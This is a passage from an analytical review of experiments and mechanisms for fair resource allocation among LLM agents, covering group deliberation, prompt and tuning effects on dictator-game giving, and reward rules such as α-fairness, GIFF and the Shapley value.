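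Language also affected whether groups agreed at all. Groups failed to agree 15 times in Spanish but four times in English. Agents using Spanish began with more varied rankings than those using English or Mandarin, and converged more slowly during the discussion.

These starting positions suggest that much of the agreement came from a preference the agents already shared. Cookson and colleagues provide some indirect support, since the single models they told to be fair tended to put collective welfare ahead of equal shares. The models may also have learned about Frohlich and Oppenheimer's much-cited result during training.

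Discussion still had some effect. The agents' individual rankings moved towards their group's choice more strongly than the students' rankings had. But a group can turn a common preference into near-unanimity without inventing anything. Suppose 80% of agents privately favor a guaranteed minimum, and groups of five always adopt the view of their initial majority. The chance that at least three of the five favor the minimum is:

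10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.94

About 94% of groups would choose the guaranteed minimum even if no argument ever persuaded a majority. Stronger evidence of a new norm would be groups often adopting a rule that most members had initially opposed, and then following it in later tasks. Deck and colleagues did not test later behavior.

### Negotiating over hospital care

Unlike the agents in the veil experiment, one of the two agents in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) had an assigned moral theory to defend. The pair negotiated over hospital care for eight patients. In a typical case, the hospital had three intensive-care beds, two ventilators, 60 units of one medicine and 50 of another, 80 nursing hours a week and three surgery slots.

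Agent A received passages from a philosophical text, such as Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* or Mill's *Utilitarianism*. Its partner had no assigned theory, so the negotiation was not between two ethical frameworks, although the paper sometimes describes it that way. The partner was neutral in half the debates, and in the other half its prompt told it to favor patients based on race, age, gender, wealth and citizenship.

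Both agents proposed a complete plan and gave reasons for it in each of three rounds. Chaki and colleagues ran 600 debates, one for each combination of 50 sets of patients, six frameworks and the two kinds of partner. They used Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, two models from 2024.

Most of the measures start with the share of a patient's needs that a plan meets. A patient who needs surgery, medicine, nursing and intensive care but doesn't get an intensive-care bed scores 0.75.

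| Agent A's framework | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Each patient's score times their chance of survival, added up |
| Rawlsian | The lowest patient's score |
| Egalitarian | Gini coefficient of nursing hours |
| Prioritarian (benefits to worse-off people count for more) | Survival gains, weighted towards patients of lower social status |
| Care ethics (dependency and relationships matter most) | Scores weighted towards more vulnerable patients |
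| Libertarian | How much the patients' scores vary |

Some of these measures are doubtful. Any amount of a resource counts as meeting the need for it, so one unit of medicine scores as well as ten. The libertarian measure is also odd, because Nozick's theory does not require similar outcomes.

Chaki and colleagues argue that fairness emerged from the negotiation, with joint plans meeting criteria that neither agent would have met alone. Their averages can't establish this. They score each agent's final plan separately and give no score for a joint plan, and they do not include the agents' first proposals for comparison. Here are the averages for the Rawlsian measure, which the paper reports for five of the six frameworks:

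| Agent A's framework | A, with neutral partner | Neutral partner | A, with biased partner | Biased partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Egalitarian | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Rawlsian | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Prioritarian | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Care ethics | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

Agent A's plan always did more for the worst-off patient than its partner's. A also scored lower with a biased partner than with a neutral one. Chaki and colleagues interpret this as A compromising to correct the bias, but it could equally mean that the bias influenced A.

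The last column is better evidence that negotiation matters. Although the biased partner had the same instructions in every row, its score ranged from 0.06 to 0.50 depending on A's assigned theory. But the partner did worst on the Rawlsian measure when A was a Rawlsian, so it wasn't simply adopting A's theory. Agent A didn't reliably follow that theory either. A prioritarian A scored higher than a Rawlsian A on the Rawlsian measure, and higher than a utilitarian A on the utilitarian one.

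The paper describes two debates in detail. In one, an egalitarian agent A faced a biased partner whose first plan gave four patients nothing. By the end, the partner offered some of them a little medicine and nursing, but A had included all four from the start. The discussion seems to have made the partner's plan less extreme, but it did not produce a shared rule. In the other debate, the partner was neutral and its first plan was nearly identical to A's, so their later agreement probably reflected mostly views they already shared.

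The other debate ended worse than it began, and it shows that agents can agree on most of a plan that is impossible to carry out. A utilitarian agent, A, and a neutral partner quickly agreed on beds, the ventilator and surgery, but both kept adding medicine for particular patients without taking it from others. Their final plans required 50 and 53 units of medicine, when the hospital had 45. The lowest patient score in A's plan also fell from 0.50 to 0.25.

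### Does Arrow's theorem apply?

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet four conditions at once: it works for every possible set of individual rankings, it ranks one option above another whenever everyone does, it ranks any two options using only how individuals rank those two, and no one individual's preferences always determine the group's.

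Chaki and colleagues attribute the agents' failure to converge on a fair plan to Arrow's theorem. The connection is weak, because their agents proposed plans and could change their minds instead of submitting fixed rankings for a rule to combine. If the entire debate were treated as such a rule, it would have to violate one of Arrow's conditions for some set of rankings, but that would not prevent two agents from agreeing on a good plan in any of the 50 hospital cases.

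Arrow's conditions also do not concern what the patients receive. The chosen plan could be fair or unfair whether one agent decides or both have a say. The hospital measures compare how well different patients do, which is information that Arrow's framework leaves out. With that information, a rule can consistently rank plans by how well the worst-off patient does.

A simpler explanation for the difficulty is that different standards favor different plans. Chaki and colleagues illustrate this with a cake for six people. Alex enjoys each extra slice more than the last, so giving him the whole cake maximizes total pleasure. Eli doesn't enjoy cake but values being included, and he gets nothing from the division unless he receives a piece, so helping the worst-off requires giving him one. Discussion can't find a division that is best by both standards, though the two sides could still agree on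 a compromise.

### Tone and explanation

Agents that argue in words may respond to a proposal's wording as well as its terms. Organizational psychologists distinguish interpersonal fairness (respectful treatment) from informational fairness (adequate explanations). In *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Binkyte (2025) adapted these ideas to agents and tested them in a pilot study with simulated negotiations over resources.

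Binkyte varied the tone of an offer and the quality of its explanation separately from the division. Both affected whether the responding agent accepted the same division, and the agent rejected some equal splits. Under a sharing rule based only on the amounts, a proposer's rudeness would not make an equal split less acceptable.

However, the prompt told the responder to assess tone and justification, so the effect comes partly from following instructions. A better controlled test would send the same messages to a responder whose prompt mentioned neither. If tone still had an effect, a group might choose a rule because its advocate was more polite, and an experimenter who saw only the vote could mistake this for a shared view of fairness.

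An explanation can also give the responder information that should change its answer. If agent A asks for 60 of 100 credits and explains that its job will fail with fewer, a responder that cares about need has a good reason to accept, which courtesy alone would not provide. Experiments on discussion should therefore vary tone and explanation independently, and check whether false or irrelevant explanations work as well as true ones.

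### Revising a view after feedback

*Learning to Be Fair*, a 2026 workshop paper, models discussion as repeated revision. Its LLM agents have different roles, relationships and moral commitments, and they share resources in two scenarios. They tell one another what they think of a division, reflect on that feedback and negotiate again. The framework includes procedural justice and the agents' satisfaction along with standard measures of the allocation.

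This design is better than a single vote for studying new norms because it can track an agent's stated view over time. Giving the agents different commitments also makes it less likely that they agree merely because their prompts say the same thing. They may still share habits from the underlying model, and an agent that changes its view after criticism may only be complying. To test for compliance, researchers could give some agents well-reasoned feedback and others equally firm feedback with poor reasons. If both groups changed their views equally often, the quality of the argument would not explain the change.

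*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a simulation in which agents with different degrees of boldness and vengefulness formed norms through dialogue alone. These included metanorms, such as a norm of punishing those who fail to punish others. This outcome is closer to a norm than a one-time vote is, because it includes enforcement. But other agents in the survey showed conformity and consensus-seeking similar to people's, which could produce agreement without persuasion.

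In another simulation, called Evolutionary Agent, agents that conformed more closely to social norms were more likely to reproduce, which spread their strategies through the population. A norm can become common this way even if no agent changes its mind. To distinguish selection from persuasion, an experimenter would need to follow the same agents throughout, ask for their views in private, and then pair them with newcomers who had not taken part in the discussion. If an agent followed the agreed rule with a newcomer against its own interest, that would be better evidence of a norm than its vote.

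## How training and prompts produce allocation behaviour

Groups of agents often agree on a rule because most of them favored it before the discussion began. That initial preference could come from four sources. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of human text, some of which discusses sharing and the dictator game. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that human raters approve of. The prompt adds instructions for a particular task. As the agent works, it also accumulates a state, which includes its transcript, notes and the results of its earlier actions.

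To test one source, an experimenter changes it and keeps the other three the same.

| Source | What to change |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | The training text, for example by removing accounts of dictator games |
| Tuning | Whether the base model or its tuned version plays |
| Prompt | The wording of the instructions |
| Carried state | The record of earlier rounds, which can be real or invented |

Pretraining takes the most compute to test because it requires training a new model, while the prompt and the state take the least. Both the prompt and the state reach the model as text, and they differ mainly in who wrote that text and when.

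### Base models and their tuned versions

One common way to tune a model rewards answers that raters like but penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behavior. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the formula for the ideal result of this training:

P_tuned(x) ∝ P_base(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

Here r(x) is the rating of answer x, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose a base model dividing $100 has a 40% chance of giving nothing, a 30% chance of giving $25 and a 30% chance of giving $50, and raters score these gifts 0, 1 and 2. If β is 1, the tuned model gives $50 about 65% of the time, and its average gift rises from $22.50 to about $38. If β is 0.5, it gives $50 about 86% of the time, and the average is about $46. Even a mild preference among raters can therefore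 lead a model that gave varied amounts to split the money evenly most of the time.

Pretraining still matters in this formula. If the base model never gives a particular answer, the tuned model won't either, however much raters like it. If raters score two gifts equally, tuning leaves the odds between them as they were in the base model. The final behavior is a product of both stages, so it generally makes no sense to ask what percentage of a model's tendency to split evenly comes from each.

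A brief search in October 2026 found no study in which a base model and its tuned version divided money in the same game. In the closest study, Shapira and colleagues tested how well the models in 120 pairs, each a base model and its tuned version, predicted 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds. In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value each round. The researchers compared the probability each model assigned to a person accepting an offer with what the person did.

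In games with several rounds, base models predicted people better than their tuned versions in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Base models still won about five times as often when both versions received identical text, so the prompt format doesn't explain the difference. Tuned models did better on games with only one round and in the first round of bargaining, where they won 61 comparisons to 32. From the second round of bargaining on, base models won 82 to 4.

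Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts a model's predictions from what people do towards what people approve of. That fits the first-round results and the even splits in many dictator games, but it isn't direct evidence about what models give. A model can predict that people will reject a low offer and still make one itself. In the bargaining data, people only accepted or rejected offers, so the models never had to predict how someone would divide the money. The tuned versions had typically been trained on both example answers and ratings, so the comparison can't show which caused the shift.

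A direct test would need a carefully chosen format, because a base model continues text and may not answer a question at all. When Shapira and colleagues replaced their half-completed record with looser wording, the probability that the base models assigned to any valid decision fell from about 90% to below 10%.

### Training a model on chosen preferences

Researchers can also fine-tune a model, training it further on a small set of examples that express a particular preference. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes two agents trained this way. Their training examples came from a utility function, a formula that scores each outcome by how strongly the agent should prefer it. The function had three parameters. All three were 0 for the "rational" agent, which made it purely self-interested. The "moral" agent differed only in one parameter,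 κ, which was 0.5.

The two agents then behaved quite differently across three kinds of game, and the rational one maximized its own payoff in most situations. However, both sometimes chose an action that was not the best one given the belief they had stated. The researchers also warn that the small and not very diverse training set may have introduced biases.

After Sadab and colleagues trained a Qwen model on refusals, it gave away almost nothing. A Qwen model they trained to persuade gave away most of the money when it held the funds. A developer could therefore accidentally make an agent more generous while training it for something else.

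These experiments show that tuning can produce almost any level of giving, but not how much of a commercial model's behavior comes from its ordinary tuning, which has much broader aims.

Fine-tuning might also teach only a surface habit, such as writing small numbers. A simple check is to ask the agent how much it will keep instead of how much it will give. A selfish agent should then answer 100 instead of 0, while one that had only learned to write small numbers would still do so. A harder test would use a game with different rules, such as one in which every dollar given away becomes four.

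### Instructions and personas

A single word in the prompt can considerably change how much a model gives away. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave away 46.4% on average when the prompt called it a decision maker, 49.1% when called a "generous" decision maker and 22.1% when called a "selfish" one. It gave nearly as much without an adjective as when called generous, and even when called selfish it gave only about 6 percentage points less than the human average.

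Longer prompts can also have large effects, as Einwiller and colleagues found with companies' system prompts. The effect of a persona is harder to predict. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* tested 14 personas on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in five decisions, including how much to give in the dictator game. The persona significantly changed the model's choices in 35.7% of the comparisons. Occupations such as mathematician had an effect more often (48.3%) than traits such as gender, age and education (26.3%).

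The answer format mattered at least as often. When the models had to pick from 21 listed options instead of writing any number, their choices changed significantly in 55% of comparisons. These percentages don't measure how much money moved. GPT-4o gave exactly $50 in all 100 of its ordinary dictator games, so even a small, consistent shift could be significant.

*Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) tested whether detailed personas make models behave like people. The study came out in March 2026 but mostly used models from 2024, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3. In each trial, the computer drew one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types and a random combination of nine characteristics from American surveys, such as age, education, income and occupation.

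Ma also varied the game. The recipient was a friend, a stranger the dictator would meet afterwards, or a stranger it would never meet. Both players started with the same amount, between $10 and $100, and the dictator received an extra sum. The dictator could share only the extra sum in the "give" version, but could also take some of the recipient's money in the "take" version.

Most of the models' gifts were either nothing or half of the extra sum. People also often choose these amounts, but many choose something in between, and about 5% give everything. Ma also checked whether 14 factors changed the models' giving in the direction that earlier human studies suggest. Llama 3.1 405B matched on 10 factors and GPT-4o on 2. When Ma instead asked the models to predict what a person with the same traits would do, Llama again matched on 10 and GPT-4o on 4.

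Changes to the situation affected the models more consistently than changes to the persona. Most models gave more to friends and to strangers they would meet, and less in the take version. Giving the persona a higher household income made Llama and Gemma more generous but Phi-3 and Qwen less generous. Ma concludes that giving a model a human identity doesn't make it behave like a human.

That conclusion seems right for these models, but the number of matches is a crude measure. It comes from comparing the models with published findings, not with people who played these exact games. Ma also kept only the trials in which the model calculated the payoffs correctly, which were 96% of trials for Llama 3.1 70B but only 5% for Qwen2.5-7B, so the Qwen results may describe an unusual set of answers. Some mismatches may also be desirable. A model that gives the same amount whatever its persona's gender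 fails to match people on that factor, but its developer may have wanted it to ignore gender.

### Changing emotion from outside and inside

A prompt can also tell a model what emotion to simulate. *Sparks of Rationality* made models "sad" in two ways before asking them to divide an amount between $5 and $15. One was a prompt that asked the model to simulate sadness. The other left the prompt unchanged and added a pattern of numbers associated with sadness to the model's internal activity as it wrote.

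Both methods increased giving in models that reason before answering, as they have in studies of people. The effects were weaker and less consistent in models that answered without reasoning.

Prompting and the internal change seem to work differently. A prompted model tends to reason about the emotion as a fact it has been given. In one example from the paper, a model works out that a gamble has the better expected payoff, then declines it because the user wants it to show fear. With the internal change, the reasoning itself takes on an emotional tone. The prompt's effect on giving could therefore come from the model acting out what it has read about sad people.

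The internal method makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the model's internal pattern for sadness may include the same learned associations. The models also resemble people only partly, since anger makes people recommend less welfare assistance but often made the models recommend more.

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* examines how a model's internal activity differs between generous and selfish prompts. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable ideas. They selected 2,048 features, or 0.024% of the total, that consistently differed between the two prompts. Features linked to fairness made words such as "split" and "equal" more likely, while those linked to self-interest did the same for words such as "zero" and "minimal".

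They then kept the generous prompt but gave some of the features the values they had under the selfish prompt. Doing this for 328 features that were most active on reasoning problems cut the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point difference between the prompts. Doing it for the same number of features chosen at random from the rest of the selection cut the gift by only 0.6 points.

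The change also carried over to other games. In a trust game, an investor decides how much to hand to a partner who may return some of it. Llama invested 16.4% of its money without intervention, 43.2% when the researchers pushed its internal activity in the generous direction, and 2.8% when they pushed it in the selfish direction. The same push barely affected its answers to three number puzzles, so the push didn't simply make the model write larger numbers.

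This is good evidence that the model uses some of the same internal features in different sharing decisions. It doesn't show where those features came from, because the researchers tested only one tuned model. If the base version had the same features and responded to them in the same way, that would suggest they came from pretraining.

### What the agent carries through a task

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* provides the best evidence that an agent's state matters. Its invented records changed how agents divided points, although the model and the decision stayed the same. But removing the agents' memory in the simulated town had no detectable effect, possibly because a record matters mainly when it contains something relevant to the decision, such as how others have treated the agent.

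In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, each model divided 100 points between itself and another player 25 times, at different exchange rates between points and money. The researchers scored how consistent the choices were, with 1 meaning that a single stable set of preferences could explain all of them. Llama scored 0.968 and Qwen 0.994 when the questions came one at a time with the earlier answers visible, but their scores fell to 0.756 and 0.889 when all 25 came in one message. GPT-4o and DeepSeek scored at least 0.994 in both formats.

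Seeing its earlier answers may help a small model stay consistent, but answering 25 questions at once is harder. The consistency score doesn't measure generosity, since an agent that always keeps everything can be perfectly consistent.

### What differences between models can prove

If two models receive the same instructions and history but divide money differently, the difference must come from the models themselves. In the procurement test, for instance, Claude Opus 4.8 gave money far more often than GPT-5.5. This is consistent with an effect of training, but it doesn't show which training step caused it. The two models come from different companies and may differ in their pretraining text, size and design as well as in their tuning.

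A developer's approach to tuning may not explain all allocation behaviour. In Ma's results, the largest and smallest Llama 3.1 models gave more when the persona was female, while the mid-sized model showed no significant effect. All three come from the same developer, so size or chance may also matter.

People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay to buy it, but every model in *Sparks of Rationality* did the reverse. Qwen3-4B would sell small items such as a mug for $5.17 on average but pay $7.89 for them. The researchers suggest that training for helpfulness leads models to name fair prices instead of self-interested ones. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess without prices from the base models.

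The evidence is strongest for the prompt, because many experiments have changed only its wording and found that the amount given changed. A record of past behavior can affect giving just as much, though researchers have tested it in far fewer settings. Deliberate fine-tuning can override a model's usual habits, but nobody seems to have measured how ordinary tuning affects giving. Of the four sources, pretraining has the least certain effect.

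The effect of tuning may also depend on the prompt. In the following table, the tuned figures are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the base figures are invented.

| Version | Gift with a neutral prompt | Gift with a "selfish" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base (invented) | 30% | 28% |
| Tuned | 46.4% | 22.1% |

With these numbers, tuning raises giving by 16.4 percentage points under the neutral prompt and lowers it by 5.9 points under the selfish one. Its clearest effect would be to make the model respond more strongly to its instructions. An experimenter who used only one of the prompts would miss this and conclude that tuning makes the model generous or selfish, depending on the prompt.

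Developers could get the real figures by running both prompts on the base model, the version trained on example answers, and then the version trained on ratings. The step at which the gifts changed would show which kind of training was responsible.

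## Fairness rules built into rewards, credit and procedures

A designer who doesn't want to rely on a model's habits can build a fairness rule into the reward an agent tries to maximize, the formula that credits agents for joint work, or the procedure agents use to make decisions. In each case the designer has to choose what to measure, and that choice largely determines whether the system treats earned resources and windfalls differently.

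### Rewards that penalize inequality

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known rule of this kind in 1999, as a model of human behavior. In their formula, a person i who receives xᵢ in a group of n people has the utility:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − e × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) ÷ (n − 1) − g × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0) ÷ (n − 1)

The sums run over the other members of the group. The weight e (for envy) sets how much a person dislikes having less than others, and g (for guilt) sets how much they dislike having more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that e is at least as large as g.

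The formula explains why people reject low offers in the ultimatum game. A responder who accepts y credits out of 100, with y below 50, gets a utility of y − e(100 − 2y). If e is 0.5, this is negative for any offer below 25, so the responder rejects the offer and both players get nothing. In the dictator game, each credit the dictator gives away reduces their own payoff by 1 and narrows the gap by 2. A dictator therefore keeps everything if g is below 0.5 and splits the credits equally if g is above 0.5.

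Because x does not reflect where the money came from, the formula predicts that dictators will give the same amount from earnings as from a windfall, which means an entitlement index of 0. This does not fit the behavior of Oxoby and Spraggon's dictators, who kept everything they had earned but shared some of their windfalls.

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave a version of this formula to agents that were neural networks learning simple video games by trial and error, not language models. The agents collected rewards at different moments, so the researchers had them compare smoothed records of recent rewards. In one game, apples grew only if somebody cleaned a river, and guilt made agents more willing to clean. In another, apples grew back more slowly if agents picked too many, and envy helped by leading agents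 to punish those who overharvested.

Envy can also make an agent destructive. With e at 0.5, an agent would pay up to one credit to destroy three of a richer partner's credits, leaving both worse off. Guilt can leave the agents that have it doing the work while agents without it collect the apples.

### α-fairness

Designers can also score the results of the whole group. α-fairness does this with one parameter, α, which sets how much extra weight goes to those with less. If zᵢ is what agent i ends up with, the score is:

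F = Σ zᵢ^(1−α) ÷ (1 − α), or Σ log zᵢ when α is 1

Suppose A and B share 60 hours of computing time. A completes four units of work per hour, and B completes one. The table shows the division of hours with the highest score when z is the work each agent completes.

| α | Hours for A | Hours for B | Work by A | Work by B | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 12 | 192 | 12 | 204 |
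| 1 | 30 | 30 | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Very large | 12 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 96 |

When α is 0, the rule is utilitarian, and as α grows, it approaches the rule of helping the worst-off. When α is 1, it maximizes the product of the agents' results, like the Nash welfare algorithm that Cookson and colleagues used for comparison. When α is above 1, the less productive agent gets more hours than the more productive one. A designer might consider that generous or wasteful, but α alone doesn't determine which agent has the better claim to the hours.

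### Correcting value estimates without retraining

Agents that learn by trial and error often estimate a Q-value for each action, the total long-run reward they expect from taking it. A central arbitrator can collect these estimates and choose the combination of actions with the highest total. Kumar and Yeoh designed GIFF (General Incentives-based Framework for Fairness) to make such an arbitrator fairer by adjusting the estimates, without retraining the agents.

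For each action, GIFF calculates how much the fairness score would change if the agent's accumulated payoff rose by the Q-value. It then calculates the average change if another agent that could take the same action did so instead. The difference between these two numbers is the agent's fairness advantage, which is usually negative for an agent that is already well-off. The adjusted value is:

(1 − β) × Q + β × (fairness gain + δ × fairness advantage × Q-gap)

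The Q-gap is how much better the action is for the agent than its worst option. As before, β is the weight on fairness, and δ sets the strength of the correction against giving more to well-off agents.

Suppose A has 80 credits, B has 20, and one job is available. The job is worth 20 credits to A and 10 to B, and an agent without the job gets nothing. With α at 1, giving A the job raises the fairness score by log(100/80), or 0.22, and giving it to B raises it by log(30/20), or 0.41. A's fairness advantage is therefore −0.18 and B's is +0.18. Without the correction, B gets the job only if β is above 0.98. With δ at 0.4, that threshold falls to 0.81.

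The correction matters most when fairness requires an agent to give something up. In one test, four agents competed for a single job over 100 steps, and any step in which the job passed from one agent to another produced no reward. If one agent kept the job throughout, the total reward was 100. Turn-taking produced 50, while the best fair schedule, with few handovers, gave each agent 24 for a total of 96. Under α-fairness, an agent's own gain always raises the score, so without the correction no agent would leave the job. With the correction, some settings of β and δ came close to the best fair schedule. Kumar and Yeoh emphasize that GIFF did this without planning over the full 100 steps, but they found those settings by comparing the results of whole runs.

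Kumar and Yeoh also simulated 1,000 shared taxis in Manhattan with real trip requests from New York. At high fairness weights, one variant of an existing ridesharing method made drivers' trip counts more unequal than they were with no fairness rule. GIFF kept reducing the inequality as the weight rose. In another test, GIFF assigned each household to one of four homelessness services, and they measured fairness across groups defined by one of 38 features, such as race or family size. For 90% of the features, GIFF achieved a 60% reduction in the Gini coefficient of the groups' average risk of becoming homeless again. Equal averages can hide large differences within a group. The coefficient can fall because the better-off groups do worse, so Kumar and Yeoh also tracked the increase in overall risk.

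GIFF counts past payoffs the same way whatever their source. If A worked for its 80 credits, the correction holds A back as much as if the credits had been a gift. The method also depends on accurate Q-values, which Kumar and Yeoh assume in their proofs. Agents that serve different users would have a reason to exaggerate how much they need a job, and GIFF has no mechanism to prevent this.

### The Shapley value

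A designer who wants to reward contribution has to decide how much each agent produced, which is difficult when agents produce more together than apart. Suppose A alone would produce 40 credits, B alone would produce 10, and together they would produce 100. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises the total when it joins, taken over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. Here that is 65 credits for A and 35 for B.

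If A joins first it adds 40, and if it joins second it adds 90 (100 − 10). The average is 65. B adds 10 if it joins first and 60 if it joins second, for an average of 35. In general, for n agents:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is what a group S would produce, and the sum covers every group without agent i, including the empty group. The first bracket is the chance that exactly the members of S have joined before i.

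*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) lists the properties that make this division attractive. Agents that contribute equally get equal credit, an agent that doesn't affect the result gets none, and the credits add up to the total. An agent that makes the group's results worse can get negative credit.

The Shapley value divides a windfall differently depending on how the designer defines v. Suppose the provider adds a refund of 20 credits. If any group would have received it, even a single agent, A and B split it equally, so A gets 75 in total and B gets 45. If the refund came only because A was a customer, A gets all of it, for a total of 85, and B still gets 35. The formula counts being the reason for a refund as a contribution, although A did no work for it. It also doesn't distinguish whether A's 40 credits came from effort, luck or a more expensive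 model.

The Shapley value can give an agent substantial credit for duplicating another's work. Yang and colleagues argue that the Shapley value discourages agents from competing, partly because an agent that does this gets almost no credit. But suppose a third agent, A2, does exactly what A does, so B and either or both of them still produce 100. A2 adds nothing to the total, but A and A2 each get 28.3, and B's credit rises to 43.3.

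Owners can also gain by splitting one agent into several. If A's owner replaces it with two agents that can do A's work only together, the two receive a combined credit of 73.3 for the same work that earned A 65. A system that pays by Shapley value therefore needs a record of who owns which agents.

Computing the value can also take a lot of computation. Three agents have eight possible groups, including the empty one, but 16 agents have 65,536. For language models, each group may mean running the task again. Yang and colleagues propose replaying the original record up to the missing agent's first action, then having the remaining agents continue with a fixed substitute in its place. The substitute could be an older model or could do nothing, and the weaker it is, the more valuable the missing agent will look. Their paper is theoretical and does not test the proposal.

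### Agents that negotiate their pay

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has self-interested agents bargain over the reward. Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan would help or harm the others, and offers or requests a payment accordingly. After the task, the agents estimate what each contributed and negotiate a final split.

In a simple test, one agent had to give up 1 unit of reward to pull a lever so that another could leave through a door and collect 10. Neither has a selfish reason to pull the lever, so without payments both get stuck. The pair gains 9 by cooperating, and the Shapley value gives each of them 4.5, so the agent at the door pays the other 5.5. Agents running on DeepSeek-V3 consistently failed without negotiation and succeeded only sometimes with ordinary negotiation. When they agreed on payments only beforehand, they cooperated but often split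 the gain unfairly. The full method brought the split close to 4.5 each.

The researchers also tested four agents in a game where they fought a monster together. An attack earned an agent 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attacks earned only 0.5. With ordinary negotiation, the agents attacked and healed but seldom drew the monster's attacks. With Shapley-Coop, they shared that job more evenly and did more damage. Their final shares of the reward were within 3 percentage points of the shares the researchers calculated from each agent's contribution. When the agents agreed on payments only beforehand, the gaps were as large as 6.3 percentage points.

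The printed formula for the final estimate, however, calculates how much the total would fall without the agent, which is not the Shapley value. It averages this amount over all groups, but the amount is the same for every group, so averaging doesn't change it. In the example with A and B, the formula gives 90 and 60, a total of 150 credits when there are only 100 to divide. The agents can use these numbers as opening claims in a negotiation, but they then have to negotiate the total down to 100.

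Bargaining favors agents that argue well. In a simulated software company, agents with job titles negotiated shares of the reward for building a painting app. The programmer demanded up to 40%, arguing "Without me, no app exists," and settled for 35%. The chief executive first asked for 20% and ended with 5%.

Hua and colleagues compared such shares with a measure that counted lines of code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. Most were close to the measured range, but for a second program, a body-mass calculator, the chief technology officer received 25%, well above the measured range of 5 to 11.7%. The programmer also received 25%, below the measured minimum of 30.9%. Hua and colleagues attribute the gaps for leadership roles to subjective judgments about management, and the officer's two decisions may have mattered more than the count reflects. Agents could also easily exploit the measure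 by writing longer code or splitting one decision into two.

### Credit as a training signal

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes a method called SHARP, which uses credit to train agents instead of paying them. A planner breaks a question into parts, and workers search for information with software tools. All of them run on the same model with different prompts. After each attempt, the method masks one worker's part of the record, keeps everything else unchanged, and checks whether the final answer is still correct:

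Credit = result of the full attempt − result with that worker masked

A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so a worker's credit is 1, 0 or −1. The planner receives a fraction of its workers' average positive credit. SHARP combines these credits with a shared reward for a correct final answer and a reward for valid tool use. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat actions that scored better than those in other attempts at the same question.

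With the Qwen3-8B model, SHARP averaged 32.56 on four tests of research and reasoning. The best rival method, which gave every agent the same reward, averaged 30.81. The gain was 3.76 points on one test but only 0.19 on another. The share of calls in which a worker made the answer worse fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, and the share in which a worker improved it rose from 11.03% to 12.96%. In more than four-fifths of calls, masking the worker did not change the result.

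This kind of credit can miss work that the group needed. In the example with A and its duplicate A2, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero, even though the group would lose 90 of its 100 credits without both. The method also gives nobody credit for a correct answer that would have appeared anyway. These gaps matter less in training, because the workers keep nothing and share one model, so the signal only needs to improve that model. A company that used the same numbers to pay the agents' owners would leave some necessary work unpaid.

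### An equal say

A group can also agree on a fair procedure and accept whatever it produces. In *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026) study agents that repeatedly choose one option for the whole group. Each choice gives every agent some reward, but the agents must learn from experience which option they like best. Under the paper's rule, each of the n agents controls a 1/n share of the probability of selecting an option, and that whole share goes to the agent's favorite.

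Suppose two of three agents get a reward of 1 from the first option and 0 from the second, while the third agent gets the reverse. If each agent has an equal say, the first option is chosen two-thirds of the time, so the expected rewards are 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33. Choosing each option half the time gives every agent an expected reward of 0.5. Always choosing the first option produces the highest total, but the third agent always gets 0.

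Caiata and colleagues prove that for some sets of preferences, no policy can give agents an equal say and also produce either the most equal outcomes possible or the highest total. Suppose agent A gets 0.5 from its favorite option, agent B gets 1 from a different one, and each gets nothing from the other's favorite.

| Goal | How often they choose A's favorite | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
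| Equal say | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Equal outcomes | 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Highest total | Never | 0 | 1 |

The conflict was usually milder in 7,776 randomly generated cases. Policies with an equal say reached 97% of the highest possible total on average. Policies that maximized the total scored only 0.78 out of 1 for equal say, and those that minimized inequality scored 0.67. All the policies scored at least 0.97 for equality, including the one that ignored it, so that measure barely distinguished them. In a test using the rankings of 50 real people, the policy with an equal say reached a total 10% below the highest possible.

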